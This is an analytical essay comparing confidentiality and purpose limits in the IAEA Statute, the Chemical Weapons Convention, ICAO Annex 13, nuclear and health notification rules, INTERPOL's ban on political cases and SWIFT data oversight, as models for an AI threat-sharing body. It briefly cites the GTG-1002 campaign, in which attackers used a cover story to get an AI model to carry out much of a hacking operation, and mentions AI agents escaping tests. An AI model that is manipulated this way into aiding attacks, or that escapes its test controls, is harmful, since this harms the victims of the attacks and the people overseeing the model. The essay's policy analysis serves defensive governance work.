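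The qualifier "so far as" applies only to the Agency's duty. Article XI.F.4 of the Statute, as published by the IAEA, requires a government receiving help with a project to promise, without qualification, not to use it for any military purpose. A government that secretly diverts material breaks this promise, but the Agency fails in its own duty only if it could have prevented the diversion. This division of responsibility is sensible for any body that cannot control things after handing them over.

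Article II also covers only the Agency's assistance, not a member's other activities. A country could therefore run a weapons programme next to an Agency-supported power station without breaching the clause, as long as it kept the two separate. The drafters had little choice, because a rule against members with military programmes would have excluded the countries whose technology the Agency needed. Under Article XXI, the Statute also could not take effect until at least three of five named countries had ratified it, and three of the five (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) already had nuclear weapons.

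Article XII sets out the enforcement procedure:

1. Inspectors visit the project, with access "at all times to all places and data", to account for nuclear material and check that the government is keeping its promise.
2. They report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board, which consists of member states, decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If so, it tells the government to put things right and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
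4. If the government does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can also suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds majority. Disputes about what the Statute means go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails and the parties have not agreed on another method.

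The Board needs this discretion because the Statute does not define "military purpose". Article XX defines enriched uranium by its isotopes, but no article specifies whether a reactor that supplies electricity to a town and its army base furthers a military purpose. The Statute also leaves unclear how the clause applies to a physicist who trains with the Agency's help and later joins a weapons laboratory.

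The physicist's case shows a second gap. Information is among the things that Article III.A.5 requires the Agency's safeguards to keep from military use. Yet the Board can demand the return only of materials and equipment, and people cannot give back what they have learned. Article VII.F forbids the Agency's staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information, but the Statute places no matching duty on governments. Under Article VIII, governments share whatever information they judge helpful, and the Agency makes it available to the others.

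### A permitted end checked against the facts: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons were harder to define because many poisons have ordinary uses. Under Article II(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), toxic chemicals and their ingredients are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

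Article II(9) lists the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. A government therefore has to state a purpose from the list, and the stock it holds has to fit that purpose.

Chlorine shows how the criterion works, because it disinfects drinking water but armies have also used it as a poison gas. Suppose a city treats 100 million litres of water a day and adds two milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It needs 200 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 73 tonnes a year. A waterworks that buys 80 tonnes a year and stores a few weeks' supply in ordinary cylinders meets the criterion. If inspectors found 800 tonnes there, some of it next to empty artillery shells, the manager could still say that the chlorine was for drinking water. The inspectors could tell from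 the quantity that it was not, without having to know his intentions.

Inspectors might never visit the waterworks, because the criterion covers every toxic chemical but routine checks concentrate on those listed in the Convention's Schedules, which do not include chlorine. A government that suspected the waterworks would have to ask for clarification or request a challenge inspection under Article IX. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, would then consider the inspectors' findings. The country that owns the chlorine therefore makes the first judgement about its purpose, and others review that judgement only if they have grounds for suspicion and are willing to make an accusation.

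Other parts of Article II set exact figures. The definition of a weapons production facility covers, among other things, equipment for making a chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. It excludes facilities that can make less than one tonne, and those where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product amounting to no more than 3 per cent of the total, if they are open to declaration and inspection. The law-enforcement exception has no such figures. It permits law enforcement "including domestic riot control", which implies that police may also use toxic chemicals for other purposes, but it does not specify which chemicals or how much.

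#### Confidential information

Inspections of chemical plants expose trade secrets, so the drafters added the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). Much of it is meant to keep information from reaching the organisation. Paragraph 1 limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs, and paragraph 8 bars inspectors from recording information they come across that is unrelated to compliance. Their reports may contain only relevant facts. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a government gets 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory.

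Other rules apply after information has been shared. The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) quotes Article VII(6) of the Convention, which requires governments to treat information they receive in confidence "exclusively in connection with its rights and obligations under this Convention". This restricts how governments use the information and, unlike the Traffic Light Protocol, is legally binding on states. The government that supplies information chooses one of three classification levels, but may not use secrecy to hide a violation. On request, a receiving government must explain how it handled the information and name the individuals who received it. None of the public terms for the AI arrangements of 2026 is as strict.

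The rules on breaches are much tougher on employees than on governments. The Director-General must investigate if a government alleges a breach. An employee who leaked information can face disciplinary measures and, in a serious case, lose immunity from prosecution. Former staff can lose financial entitlements. A government that appears responsible must help the investigation "to the extent possible" and take appropriate legal action at home. The Director-General may also take the matter to the Executive Council.

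Some disputes can go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations, although two governments can agree beforehand to accept its decision as final. Under paragraph 22 of the Annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a chemical company that lost a secret this way could not recover the cost from the organisation.

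The policy recognises that a breach can involve misusing information for private advantage, but most of its procedure covers unauthorised disclosure. A disclosure usually has a recipient who might reveal the breach. A government that secretly passed a process diagram to an engineer in its own chemical industry would break Article VII(6), and the supplier of the diagram might never find out.

### A single objective: aviation's Annex 13

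The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets the standards for accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Paragraph 3.1, as reproduced in an ICAO workshop presentation, makes the prevention of accidents and incidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Paragraph 3.2 requires each state to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere (Desjardin, 2020, *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*).

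The reasoning is that a pilot who expects prosecutors to read her statement will say less, so the next crew to meet the same fault will know less about it.

Governments added this rule later. The amendment table in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) dates the first edition to 1951 and lists the objective of an investigation, along with privileged status for certain records, only among the changes that took effect in 1976. The standard separating investigations from proceedings about blame followed in 1994. ICAO strengthened the rules on disclosure several times. According to an ICAO manual, its Assembly asked for more protection in 2013, and a group of experts then worked on the main provision, Standard 5.12. The repeated revisions suggest that the earlier wording had not settled the matter, although they do not show how often courts or newspapers obtained records. This history offers the founders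 of an AI body some reassurance that members can add or strengthen a limit later if they want to.

Protected records include witness statements, crew members' medical details, flight recordings and transcripts. According to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023), protection for cockpit voice and image recordings begins when the accident occurs and continues after investigators publish their final report.

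Standard 5.12 allows the investigating state to release such records for other purposes only if an authority chosen by the state decides that the benefit of disclosing or using the record outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. If a prosecutor wants the cockpit recording from a crash, the authority must first be satisfied that the court cannot establish an important fact without it. If radar data could establish that fact, the prosecutor does not get the recording. Otherwise, the authority considers matters such as why the record was made, how the prosecutor intends to use it, whether safeguards can prevent further disclosure, and whether the evidence points to gross negligence or a crime.

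Because each state chooses its own authority, two countries could make opposite decisions about identical recordings, and ICAO cannot overrule either. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention also allows states to depart from Annex 13's standards if they notify ICAO of the difference. Pilots may therefore have less confidentiality in some countries than in others under the same rule.

Annex 13 guards against cover-ups by having investigators publish their findings. The flow chart in IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) shows a preliminary report with factual information within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months, or a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. Participants from other states need consent to release information while the investigation continues, and raw testimony stays protected even though the findings are made public. SAFE, the Linux Foundation's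 draft exchange for AI incidents, has a similar 30-day target but so far no independent investigator to write the report.

If the shared body does not assign blame, another body still has to. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal. Their study left out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so it supports a no-blame rule more strongly for accidents than for espionage.

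### A threshold that triggers a warning: nuclear accidents and disease

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* that September, and it took effect a month later. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention.

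Article 1 limits the duty to warn to accidents that meet three conditions. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor "wherever located" or a radioactive power source in a space object. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". When an accident meets all three conditions, Article 2 requires the state to notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA.

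The definition sets no radiation level. The state that had the accident decides whether the release might matter abroad, and a warning may embarrass the officials who make that decision. They could reasonably judge that a small leak will stay inside the country, and if the wind then changes, the neighbours learn late. Accidents outside Article 1, such as those with nuclear weapons, fall under Article 3, which lets governments notify others but does not oblige them to.

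Article 5(3) reverses the chemical treaty's default on confidentiality. Recipients may use the information without restriction unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. This default is easy to accept for data on wind speeds and isotopes, because the data help a neighbour protect its people and are of little use in an attack.

The International Health Regulations (2005), the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on outbreaks, break the judgement into smaller questions. Four diseases, smallpox and SARS among them, are so alarming that a government must report even one case. For other events, national officials work through a decision instrument in Annex 2, which consists of four questions. Two positive answers mean that they must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The questions would not need much rewriting for AI:

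| Question in Annex 2 of the Health Regulations | Possible question for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Is the effect on public health serious? | Has the incident caused serious harm, or nearly done so? |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Did the attacker or the model do something that earlier tests and cases had not shown? |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the same method work on models or targets in other countries? |
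| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Might another government block the model or restrict its use? |

The GTG-1002 campaign would easily have passed the test, because the break-ins succeeded, the AI did so much of the work, and the cover story might have fooled other models. Two of these three facts would have been enough. But for the first few days, only Anthropic could have answered the test's questions.

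The Health Regulations partly remedy this dependence by allowing WHO to take reports from other sources, such as journalists or doctors, and ask the government concerned to verify them. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an international emergency, with advice from a committee of experts.

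Under Article 11, WHO may use what a government notifies only to verify and assess the event and to offer help. It generally may not share the details with other governments until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread or a declared emergency. This gives governments some reason to report early, before their trading partners hear of the outbreak. But words such as "serious" and "unusual" are open to interpretation, and officials answering the fourth question are reminded that honest reporting may reduce their country's trade.

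### Applying the treaty wordings to AI

The chemical criterion would be hard to apply to AI threat intelligence, although it looks like the most attractive model. It lets an inspector test a claim of good intentions against the quantity of a chemical, but a description of an AI model's weakness has no comparable quantity, and defenders and attackers need the same text. Permitting use for protection adds to the difficulty. GTG-1002's operators claimed that purpose, and nothing in a jailbreak description would show whether the next person to claim it was telling the truth.

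The one quantity in AI that resembles tonnes of chlorine is the computing power used to train a model. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set number of operations. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. They also cite the argument that computing power is easy to detect and count because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain.

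A training-compute threshold could help with a membership rule. The body could admit every developer above the threshold, or require them to join, though it would have to lower the threshold as training methods improved. The threshold would not help restrict how members use shared warnings, because the amount of compute describes the model, not the warning about it. Test results are not a good substitute either. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's score significantly, and that a model that does well on a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous in practice.

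A weaker version of the criterion might still work when the body releases a file. Staff could compare the detail a member requests with its stated purpose. An electricity company that fears GTG-1002 needs the attackers' server addresses, while a developer training a safeguard may need the full cover story. If the electricity company also asks for the cover story, staff can ask why, as an inspector would ask about the extra 720 tonnes. The comparison is useless after they send the file, because a member can use a copy for an attack while the original stays in place.

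A ban on certain uses has the same weakness, because the IAEA's inspectors enforce the agency's ban by accounting for physical material. Such a ban would still be worth writing, but for AI it shouldn't cover every "military purpose", because armed forces defend the networks of hospitals and power companies as well as attacking foreign ones. A promise not to use shared information for offensive operations or commercial advantage would fit the dangers better. The IAEA's division of duties could carry over unchanged, with members promising outright and the body promising to police them so far as it is able.

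Annex 13 depends least on measuring information. Investigators can keep the most sensitive records private and publish only what others need to prevent a repetition, and it is fairly easy to see whether a published report assigns blame. This approach would suit incidents where an AI agent escapes from a test. It suits attacks less well, because governments will want to know who was responsible and may want to arrest them. It also needs national laws to support it, since an AI body's charter could not by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its logs.

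Thresholds would be even easier to carry over, but they only determine when a member must report. A body that copied Annex 2 of the Health Regulations would get warnings sooner, but it would still need rules for what recipients do with them.

The treaty texts don't show how well any of these rules would work under pressure. The OPCW's policy describes the Confidentiality Commission's composition, meetings and voting in detail, but this doesn't show whether a government has ever trusted it with a dispute. The 24-hour deadline in the Health Regulations starts when an assessment ends, so a ministry that assesses slowly can report late and still meet it. Governments have alleged misuse of inspection data despite strict confidentiality clauses, and the clauses don't show whether those allegations were true. Decisions on difficult cases are better evidence, and INTERPOL, which bars political cases,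 has had to make many of them.

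## INTERPOL's ban on political cases and how it is decided

INTERPOL passes requests and warnings between the police forces of 196 countries. Its best-known product is the Red Notice, a request to police in every member country to find a wanted person and, if their own law permits, detain that person for extradition. INTERPOL makes no arrests itself, and each country decides what legal force a notice has. Like the proposed AI body, it distributes information that others act on. Its officials have applied a purpose test to named individuals since the 1950s, so outsiders can study their decisions as well as the written rule.

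### The mandate and the ban

Article 2 of INTERPOL's Constitution gives it the broad task of promoting the "widest possible mutual assistance" between criminal police forces. The article directs this work at ordinary crimes and requires INTERPOL to respect national laws and the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 3 forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character".

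INTERPOL's *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide that headquarters staff compiled from their own decisions, gives three reasons for the ban. The ban keeps INTERPOL neutral, protects people from persecution, and follows extradition law, which has long let countries refuse to hand over political offenders. Neutrality would probably matter most to an AI body. Police in two hostile countries will keep exchanging information about murderers only if neither expects the other to use the network against its politicians or soldiers.

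The two articles bar different requests. A request to arrest someone for being gay would fail Article 2 but not Article 3, unless the persecution had religious grounds. A request that drew INTERPOL into a dispute between two governments could fail Article 3 even if it threatened nobody's rights. Under Article 2, the staff rely heavily on outside findings. They do not investigate whether police tortured a suspect, but they will act on a conclusion by a court or a UN committee that it happened. They also do not weigh the evidence of guilt, so a refusal under either article does not mean the wanted person is innocent.

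### Where the predominance test came from

The ban is older than INTERPOL's Constitution. In 1930 the organization's predecessor, the International Criminal Police Commission, recommended that members publish wanted notices only for crimes with no political character. In 1948 it added a ban on political, religious and racial matters to its statutes.

That wording did not stop Czechoslovakia's communist government from using the network to seek the arrest of citizens who had fled to West Germany. The FBI left the organisation in 1950. Historians usually connect the two events, although J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, also seems to have thought that membership brought his agency little. In 1951 the General Assembly, where every member country has a vote, adopted the predominance test. The timing suggests a connection to the FBI's departure but does not prove one, and INTERPOL's own history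 of the rule does not mention the FBI between 1948 and 1951.

The 1951 resolution asked members not to send requests about offences "of a predominantly political, racial or religious character", even if the facts also amounted to an ordinary crime in the requesting country. The present Constitution, adopted in 1956, added military matters. In 1984 the Assembly told staff to examine each case separately and in context, and listed some inherently political offences, including treason and espionage. An AI threat body could hardly exclude espionage, since espionage campaigns like GTG-1002 are among the main things its members would want to hear about.

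The 1984 resolution also barred INTERPOL from cases about politicians' official acts. Ten years later the Assembly decided this had been a mistake and told staff to assess politicians like anyone else. It also allowed cooperation on genocide and war crimes, which INTERPOL had previously treated as banned. INTERPOL says the general trend has been to narrow Article 3. Each change let it accept cases it would once have refused, which widened its mandate without amending the article, though members voted for the changes openly.

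### How a request goes through the test

Treason is what lawyers call a pure political offence, because it contains no ordinary crime. In a relative offence the two are mixed, as when someone with a political motive bombs a religious site and kills civilians. Staff need the predominance test only for mixed cases. In outline, a request for a Red Notice goes through these stages:

1. A National Central Bureau, the police office that represents a member country, sends INTERPOL the charges, a summary of the facts and details of the arrest warrant.
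2. Headquarters staff review the request before publication and refuse it if the offence is purely political. Friling Law's *How To Challenge Politically Motivated And Abusive INTERPOL Red Notices* (2026) names the reviewers as the Notices and Diffusions Task Force.
3. If the case is mixed, the staff look past the name of the charge to the underlying facts. They weigh the seven factors listed in Article 34(3) of INTERPOL's Rules on the Processing of Data, and may ask the bureau for more information.
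4. They publish the notice, refuse it, or accept part of the request.
5. After publication they can reopen the case when new information arrives. The wanted person can also ask the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, a separate review body, to delete the data.

INTERPOL's staff can also accept a request in part. If a suspect would risk serious abuse after extradition, they can refuse the Red Notice but still record the suspect's possible links to an organised crime group in an analysis file. If the only problem is a discriminatory phrase or an unnecessary personal detail, they can remove it and process the rest. An AI body could take the same approach to Anthropic's complaint that Chinese firms had copied Claude.

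### A bribery charge against an opposition politician

One case in the Repository shows how staff weigh the factors. A country wanted a Red Notice for a man accused of taking large bribes several years earlier, when he headed a city district. He openly opposed the ruling party. The authorities had opened four criminal cases against him two years after the alleged bribery and after he refused to resign.

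| Factor in Article 34(3) | What the published summary reports | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the offence | Bribery, an ordinary crime | For publication |
| Status of the person | District head and open opponent of the ruling party | Against |
| Source of the data | His own country; no comment on its record | None stated |
| Position of another national bureau or international body | An international organisation had highlighted the political side of the case | Against |
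| Obligations under international law | Nothing reported | None stated |
| Implications for INTERPOL's neutrality | Nothing reported | None stated |
| General context | Four criminal cases, opened after he refused to resign | Against |

The staff concluded that his status, the international organisation's view and the context outweighed the ordinary nature of the offence, and they declined the request.

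Other cases in the same chapter suggest that personal gain usually counts heavily against a politician. The staff published a notice for a former president who had used an emergency decree while in office to award a contract without competitive bidding. His country's bureau had reported that he profited personally and that the contract was overpriced by several million dollars. The staff refused a notice for another former president, whose economic decisions had damaged the treasury but had brought him nothing. Yet the district head's alleged bribes also involved personal gain, and the context outweighed them. Because the factors have no fixed weights, two careful officials could disagree about a close case without either misreading the rule, though an experienced official could predict many of the outcomes.

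This flexibility has drawbacks. If the district head did take the bribes, INTERPOL's refusal made him harder to catch, although his country could still ask another government directly for his extradition. The published summary also omits his name, his country and the date, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot check it against the facts.

### The Commission that reviews published data

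The Commission has seven members in two chambers. The three-member Supervisory and Advisory Chamber oversees how INTERPOL processes data in general, and the five-member Requests Chamber decides applications from people who want to see, correct or delete data about themselves. The chair, currently Teresa McHenry of the United States, sits in both. Grossman Young's *Candidates Announced for Election to Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files* lists the other members' countries as Belgium, Tunisia, Lebanon, Morocco, the United Kingdom and France. Members serve five-year terms, which can be renewed once for three years.

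The Commission's independence depends partly on how its members are chosen. Member countries nominate candidates, INTERPOL's Executive Committee checks that they are eligible, and the General Assembly votes. All seven seats fall vacant on 11 March 2027, according to INTERPOL (2026), so the Assembly that met in Hong Kong from 30 November 2026 had to fill them. Those it elected included Padmini Singh, Director of Prosecution at India's Central Bureau of Investigation, who received 83 of 131 votes. DT Next's *India's Padmini Singh elected to key Interpol oversight panel* notes that her agency is also India's National Central Bureau, the office that sends INTERPOL India's requests. Her nearly three decades as a prosecutor should help her recognise weak cases, but someone whom the Indian police want to arrest would have reason to doubt her neutrality unless she took no part in the case, even though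 nobody has suggested that she would favour her own country.

The Commission's rules give it one month to decide whether a request is admissible, then four months to decide on access to data or nine months to decide on correction or deletion. The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA), an organisation of defence lawyers, reports in *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) that the Commission very often misses these limits. In its report for 2023, the Commission admitted to "significantly increased delays" and blamed limited resources, growing demand and the need to get more information from the parties. Countries can add to the delay. ECBA's members do not know what deadline a national bureau has for answering the Commission's questions, and do not always know what happens if it does not answer. A country that expects to lose therefore has a reason to reply slowly and keep its notice in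 force.

ECBA also criticises the Commission for not showing applicants the requesting country's answers before it decides, even when the country does not object to sharing them. The country can usually work out what the applicant has alleged from the Commission's questions. The applicant first reads the country's answers in the decision and can then respond only by asking for a revision. By contrast, the UN Human Rights Committee forwards each side's submissions to the other.

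A country may ask the Commission to withhold sensitive evidence from the applicant, but it must justify the restriction and say whether a summary is possible. If the country neither answers the Commission's questions properly nor permits disclosure, the Commission may delete the data, because the applicant had no fair chance to reply. An AI body would face the same problem whenever an intelligence service accused someone and refused to explain how it knew. It could likewise give much less weight to accusations that nobody may examine.

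The Assembly amended the Commission's rules in November 2025. INTERPOL's *About the CCF* explains that, under the new Article 33(5), headquarters staff decide first if they are already reviewing someone's data when that person's request reaches the Commission. This could spare the Commission some work if the staff delete bad data quickly. It could also make the applicant wait for independent review while the office that may have approved the notice reconsiders it.

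### Complaints, refusals and deletions

The Commission received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, the most in its history and up from 975 in 2017, according to Red Notice Law Journal's (2026) summary of the Commission's annual report. The total does not measure abuse, because requests include inquiries from people who only want to know whether INTERPOL holds data about them, as well as demands for deletion and applications to revise earlier decisions, according to a second post in the journal.

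la diaria's *Alerta roja para los opositores* reports that INTERPOL issued 19,568 Red Notices in 2025, up from 10,904 in 2015. Some of the increase in complaints may follow from this increase in notices. In 2021 INTERPOL issued 23,716 notices and diffusions (a more direct kind of request), and its headquarters rejected or deleted 1,615, roughly seven for every hundred issued.

None of these totals separates Article 3 cases from the rest, so they cannot show how often the ban on political cases changes the outcome. INTERPOL lists five excerpts from the Commission's decisions for 2024, two of them labelled Article 3, and four for 2025, none with that label. The others concern matters such as family disputes, inaccurate data and a person's right not to be tried twice for the same offence. These excerpts were selected for publication, so they don't show what share of all cases involves Article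 3. With only five excerpts from a year with 2,586 requests, lawyers also have little precedent to work with.

The fullest public count is for Russia. In *How Russia games Interpol to target Ukrainians*, Rhys Davies, a barrister who defends people against Red Notices, writes that people have challenged at least 700 Russian notices over the past decade and that the Commission has struck down about 400 of them. Davies does not break these down by ground either. The success rate is about 57 per cent, which may overstate the share of all Russian notices that are abusive, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain.

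### Ordinary charges and direct messages

A government that wants to use INTERPOL against a political opponent usually charges him with something other than opposition. Friling Law lists fraud, embezzlement, tax evasion, money laundering and extremism among these charges, and terrorism is another. According to la diaria, Tajikistan exploits European fears of Islamist attacks to pursue its critics abroad, and in 2024 this country of about ten million people had more Red Notices in force than any country except Russia and Peru. Some Tajik citizens have committed real attacks, which makes the false accusations harder to identify.

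Igor Pestrikov's case shows why a reviewer can struggle to recognise a political case from its file. He was a large shareholder in Russian metals companies, including a magnesium plant. He says that government ministers pressed him before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to sell only within Russia, and that he refused because he did not want his products used in weapons. The state nationalised his companies and investigated him for financial crimes. He fled to France, asked for asylum and learned from INTERPOL that a Russian request for his arrest had passed its checks, as the Macedonian news site Meta.mk reported in January 2026. A file on such a case would describe a businessman, some companies and an alleged fraud. It would omit the ministers' demands, because the government that writes the file has no reason to include them.

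The Russian request was a diffusion, which a national bureau sends directly to the countries it chooses and records in INTERPOL's database at the same time. Headquarters checks diffusions too, but police abroad may already have the request by then. National bureaus can also send a "message" directly to the recipient and can choose not to record it in the database. Article 3 covers everything INTERPOL does, including messages, but a reviewer is less likely to come across a message, and the person it concerns is even less likely to.

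An AI body would be open to the same evasion. If members can warn one another directly over its network, the purpose test can stop only the warnings they send to the staff first.

### The extra checks on Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, INTERPOL introduced extra checks on Russian requests. Russia could no longer send diffusions directly to other countries. INTERPOL headquarters had to review them first and circulated only those that complied with the rules. Other members could still send theirs directly.

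A whistleblower gave the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose thousands of files, which suggest that the checks did not stop the abuse. According to Meta.mk's account of the investigation, the Commission received more complaints about Russia over the past decade than about any other country, and three times as many as about Turkey, which came second. The whistleblower said that INTERPOL had quietly dropped some of the stricter measures in 2025. INTERPOL replied that its operations lead to the arrest of thousands of serious criminals each year and that it had strengthened its safeguards in recent years.

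Tatlow (2026) reports in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* that even specialists are not certain whether the measures still apply, though Charlie Magri, a lawyer who once worked at INTERPOL, believes it has lifted them at least in part. INTERPOL does not announce which countries are under "corrective measures", which range from closer monitoring to the loss of services such as Red Notices. A spokesperson told Tatlow that confidentiality encourages the country concerned to cooperate and avoids politicising the process. This argument has some merit, since a government that INTERPOL has publicly shamed may also stop helping with murder cases. But when the measures are secret, police elsewhere get no warning to treat that country's requests with care, and outsiders cannot object if the measures end too early.

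Davies, less flatteringly, thinks INTERPOL is reluctant to act because it fears appearing to take sides in the war. If he is right, concern for neutrality is keeping INTERPOL from enforcing Article 3, which exists to protect that neutrality.

### The critics and the reforms

A small group of defence lawyers produces much of the public criticism. Davies and Ben Keith edit Red Notice Monitor, a website about INTERPOL, and Davies says he advised the BBC's reporters throughout their investigation. *The Red Notice Trap* (Keith and Davies, 2026) accuses China of abusing Red Notices and treats Hong Kong as part of the same pattern. Magri and Sandra Grossman, another frequent critic, work together and represent clients in the same field. These lawyers see case files that nobody else sees, but they mostly see the cases of people who say they are innocent, and INTERPOL's failings bring them work. Parliamentarians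 have reached similar conclusions. Davies's *Interpol Red Notices and transnational repression* reports that a joint committee of the British Parliament named China, Russia and Turkey as the most prolific abusers in July 2025. China says it follows INTERPOL's rules.

INTERPOL has responded to some of this pressure. In 2016 its Assembly adopted the statute that sets the Commission's present deadlines and procedures. The following year, a draft resolution at the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for stronger checks before publication and for detailed published interpretations of Articles 2 and 3 (PACE, 2017). In November 2024 INTERPOL added guidance on human rights to the Repository, which until then had covered only Article 3, and described this as the first time it had explained how it applies that part of the test (INTERPOL, 2024). A review of the Commission's statute was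 still under way in July 2026, when INTERPOL invited outside comments (*Call for contributions from Civil Society*, 2026).

Other changes have given the reviewers more to do. The Silver Notice, a request to trace a suspect's assets, became permanent at the Hong Kong Assembly after a pilot that began in 2025. Keith told Tatlow that it has fewer checks than a Red Notice, and that banks may freeze an account long before anyone can get the notice removed.

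The organisation has also begun to use AI on police information. In late 2025 it announced Nexus, which helps to structure and deliver police messages, and AVA, a virtual assistant that translates and summarises documents. Red Notice Monitor asks how INTERPOL could ensure that a machine-written summary complies with Articles 2 and 3. The concern is reasonable, because the decisive facts in the bribery case were the man's politics and the timing of the prosecutions. A summary that kept the charge but left out those details would have made him look like an ordinary criminal. If the tools also work on data in national databases, INTERPOL could be helping with cases it would have refused to circulate.

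On 17 December 2025 INTERPOL's Committee on the Processing of Data adopted principles for processing data with AI, along with a definition of AI systems. The project's scientific adviser says on the Politecnico di Torino website that the work took more than a year. Three weeks before the adoption, the General Assembly had made only one amendment to the data rules, deleting an article on notices for stolen works of art, according to Grossman Young's *GYH Team Published in International Enforcement Law Reporter*. A task-force officer applying the AI principles would still have to decide, for example, whether to read the original file before relying on an AI summary of it.

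### What the test needs in order to work

The Commission can decide only the cases that reach it. A dissident who suspects that he is on the list and stops travelling may never ask the Commission to check. Police may arrest someone on a diffusion and return him to his home country before he has heard of the Commission. When headquarters refuses a request, the target may never learn of it, and outsiders cannot examine the refusal, though it counts as a success. The known cases therefore show that INTERPOL's test can stop political requests, including some that a government presented as ordinary crime, but they do not show what share it stops. Complaints could be growing because there is more abuse, because there are more notices or because more people know that they can complain.

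The test works best with a full case file. INTERPOL's staff have a named person, a charge, an account of what the person did and a national bureau they can question. They also look beyond the file at the person's politics, similar requests from the same country and what courts have found. A typical threat warning contains much less information. It may include server addresses, a description of a technique and a guess about who is responsible, and its sender may not want to reveal more.

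At INTERPOL, permanent staff make the first decision and a separate commission reviews it. This arrangement would suit an AI body, but the body would have fewer neutral reviewers to choose from. It is easy to find a country with no stake in a Russian fraud case, but much harder to find an expert on frontier models who has never worked for a frontier developer, a government security agency or one of their contractors.

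Time is the hardest of the three to supply, because a warning about an active attack may be useless within days. INTERPOL deals with urgency by making a quick decision before publication and a slower one afterwards. The case of Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from China, shows the weakness of that arrangement. Moroccan police detained him at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a Chinese Red Notice. INTERPOL withdrew the notice the following month, apparently after receiving new information and well within the Commission's nine-month limit, but Morocco kept him in jail for 43 months.

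## Audited use restrictions: bank-transfer data and US cyber-threat sharing

INTERPOL's reviewers decide whether a request may go out, but they have little control over what police do with it afterwards. In two American programmes, someone checks whether officials follow the limits on how they use information. In one, overseers watch US Treasury analysts search records of international bank transfers. In the other, companies send cyber-threat information to the government under a law that lists what officials may do with it, and inspectors general, the auditors inside federal agencies, report on compliance.

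### From a Treasury order to a watched search

SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury started the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, under which it ordered SWIFT to hand over messages stored in the United States, for use only against terrorism. At the time, SWIFT kept identical copies of the messages in Europe and the United States. In January 2010 it split its system into two zones, and the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep getting the messages held in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the European Parliament rejected a first version and accepted a revised one that July.

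Article 5 of the *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010) lets the US Treasury process the data "exclusively for the prevention, investigation, detection, or prosecution of terrorism or its financing". It also bans data mining and any other automated profiling.

About once a month the Treasury orders SWIFT to transfer messages in bulk. It chooses them by message type and region, so the order covers everyone whose payments fall into those categories. Europol, the EU's police agency, gets a copy at the same time and must verify that the order describes the data clearly, shows why the Treasury needs them, is "tailored as narrowly as possible" and leaves out the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme for euro transfers within Europe. Once Europol confirms this, the order becomes binding in the EU as well as the United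 States, and SWIFT sends the data.

Suppose a Treasury analyst has evidence that a man in Marseille is paying for fighters to travel to Syria. The software will not run a search on his name until the analyst enters the evidence of a link to terrorism. It logs who made the search, when, with what terms and why, and it aborts any search that could return more than 10,000 leads. An overseer reviews the search as it happens or within one working day, and can ask for a better justification or block it. The Treasury does not pass on any results until the overseers have finished their review. SWIFT appointed three of the full-time overseers the Commission describes. The Commission appointed another, who needed American agreement and a security clearance. The Treasury must delete within five years any message that no search has extracted.

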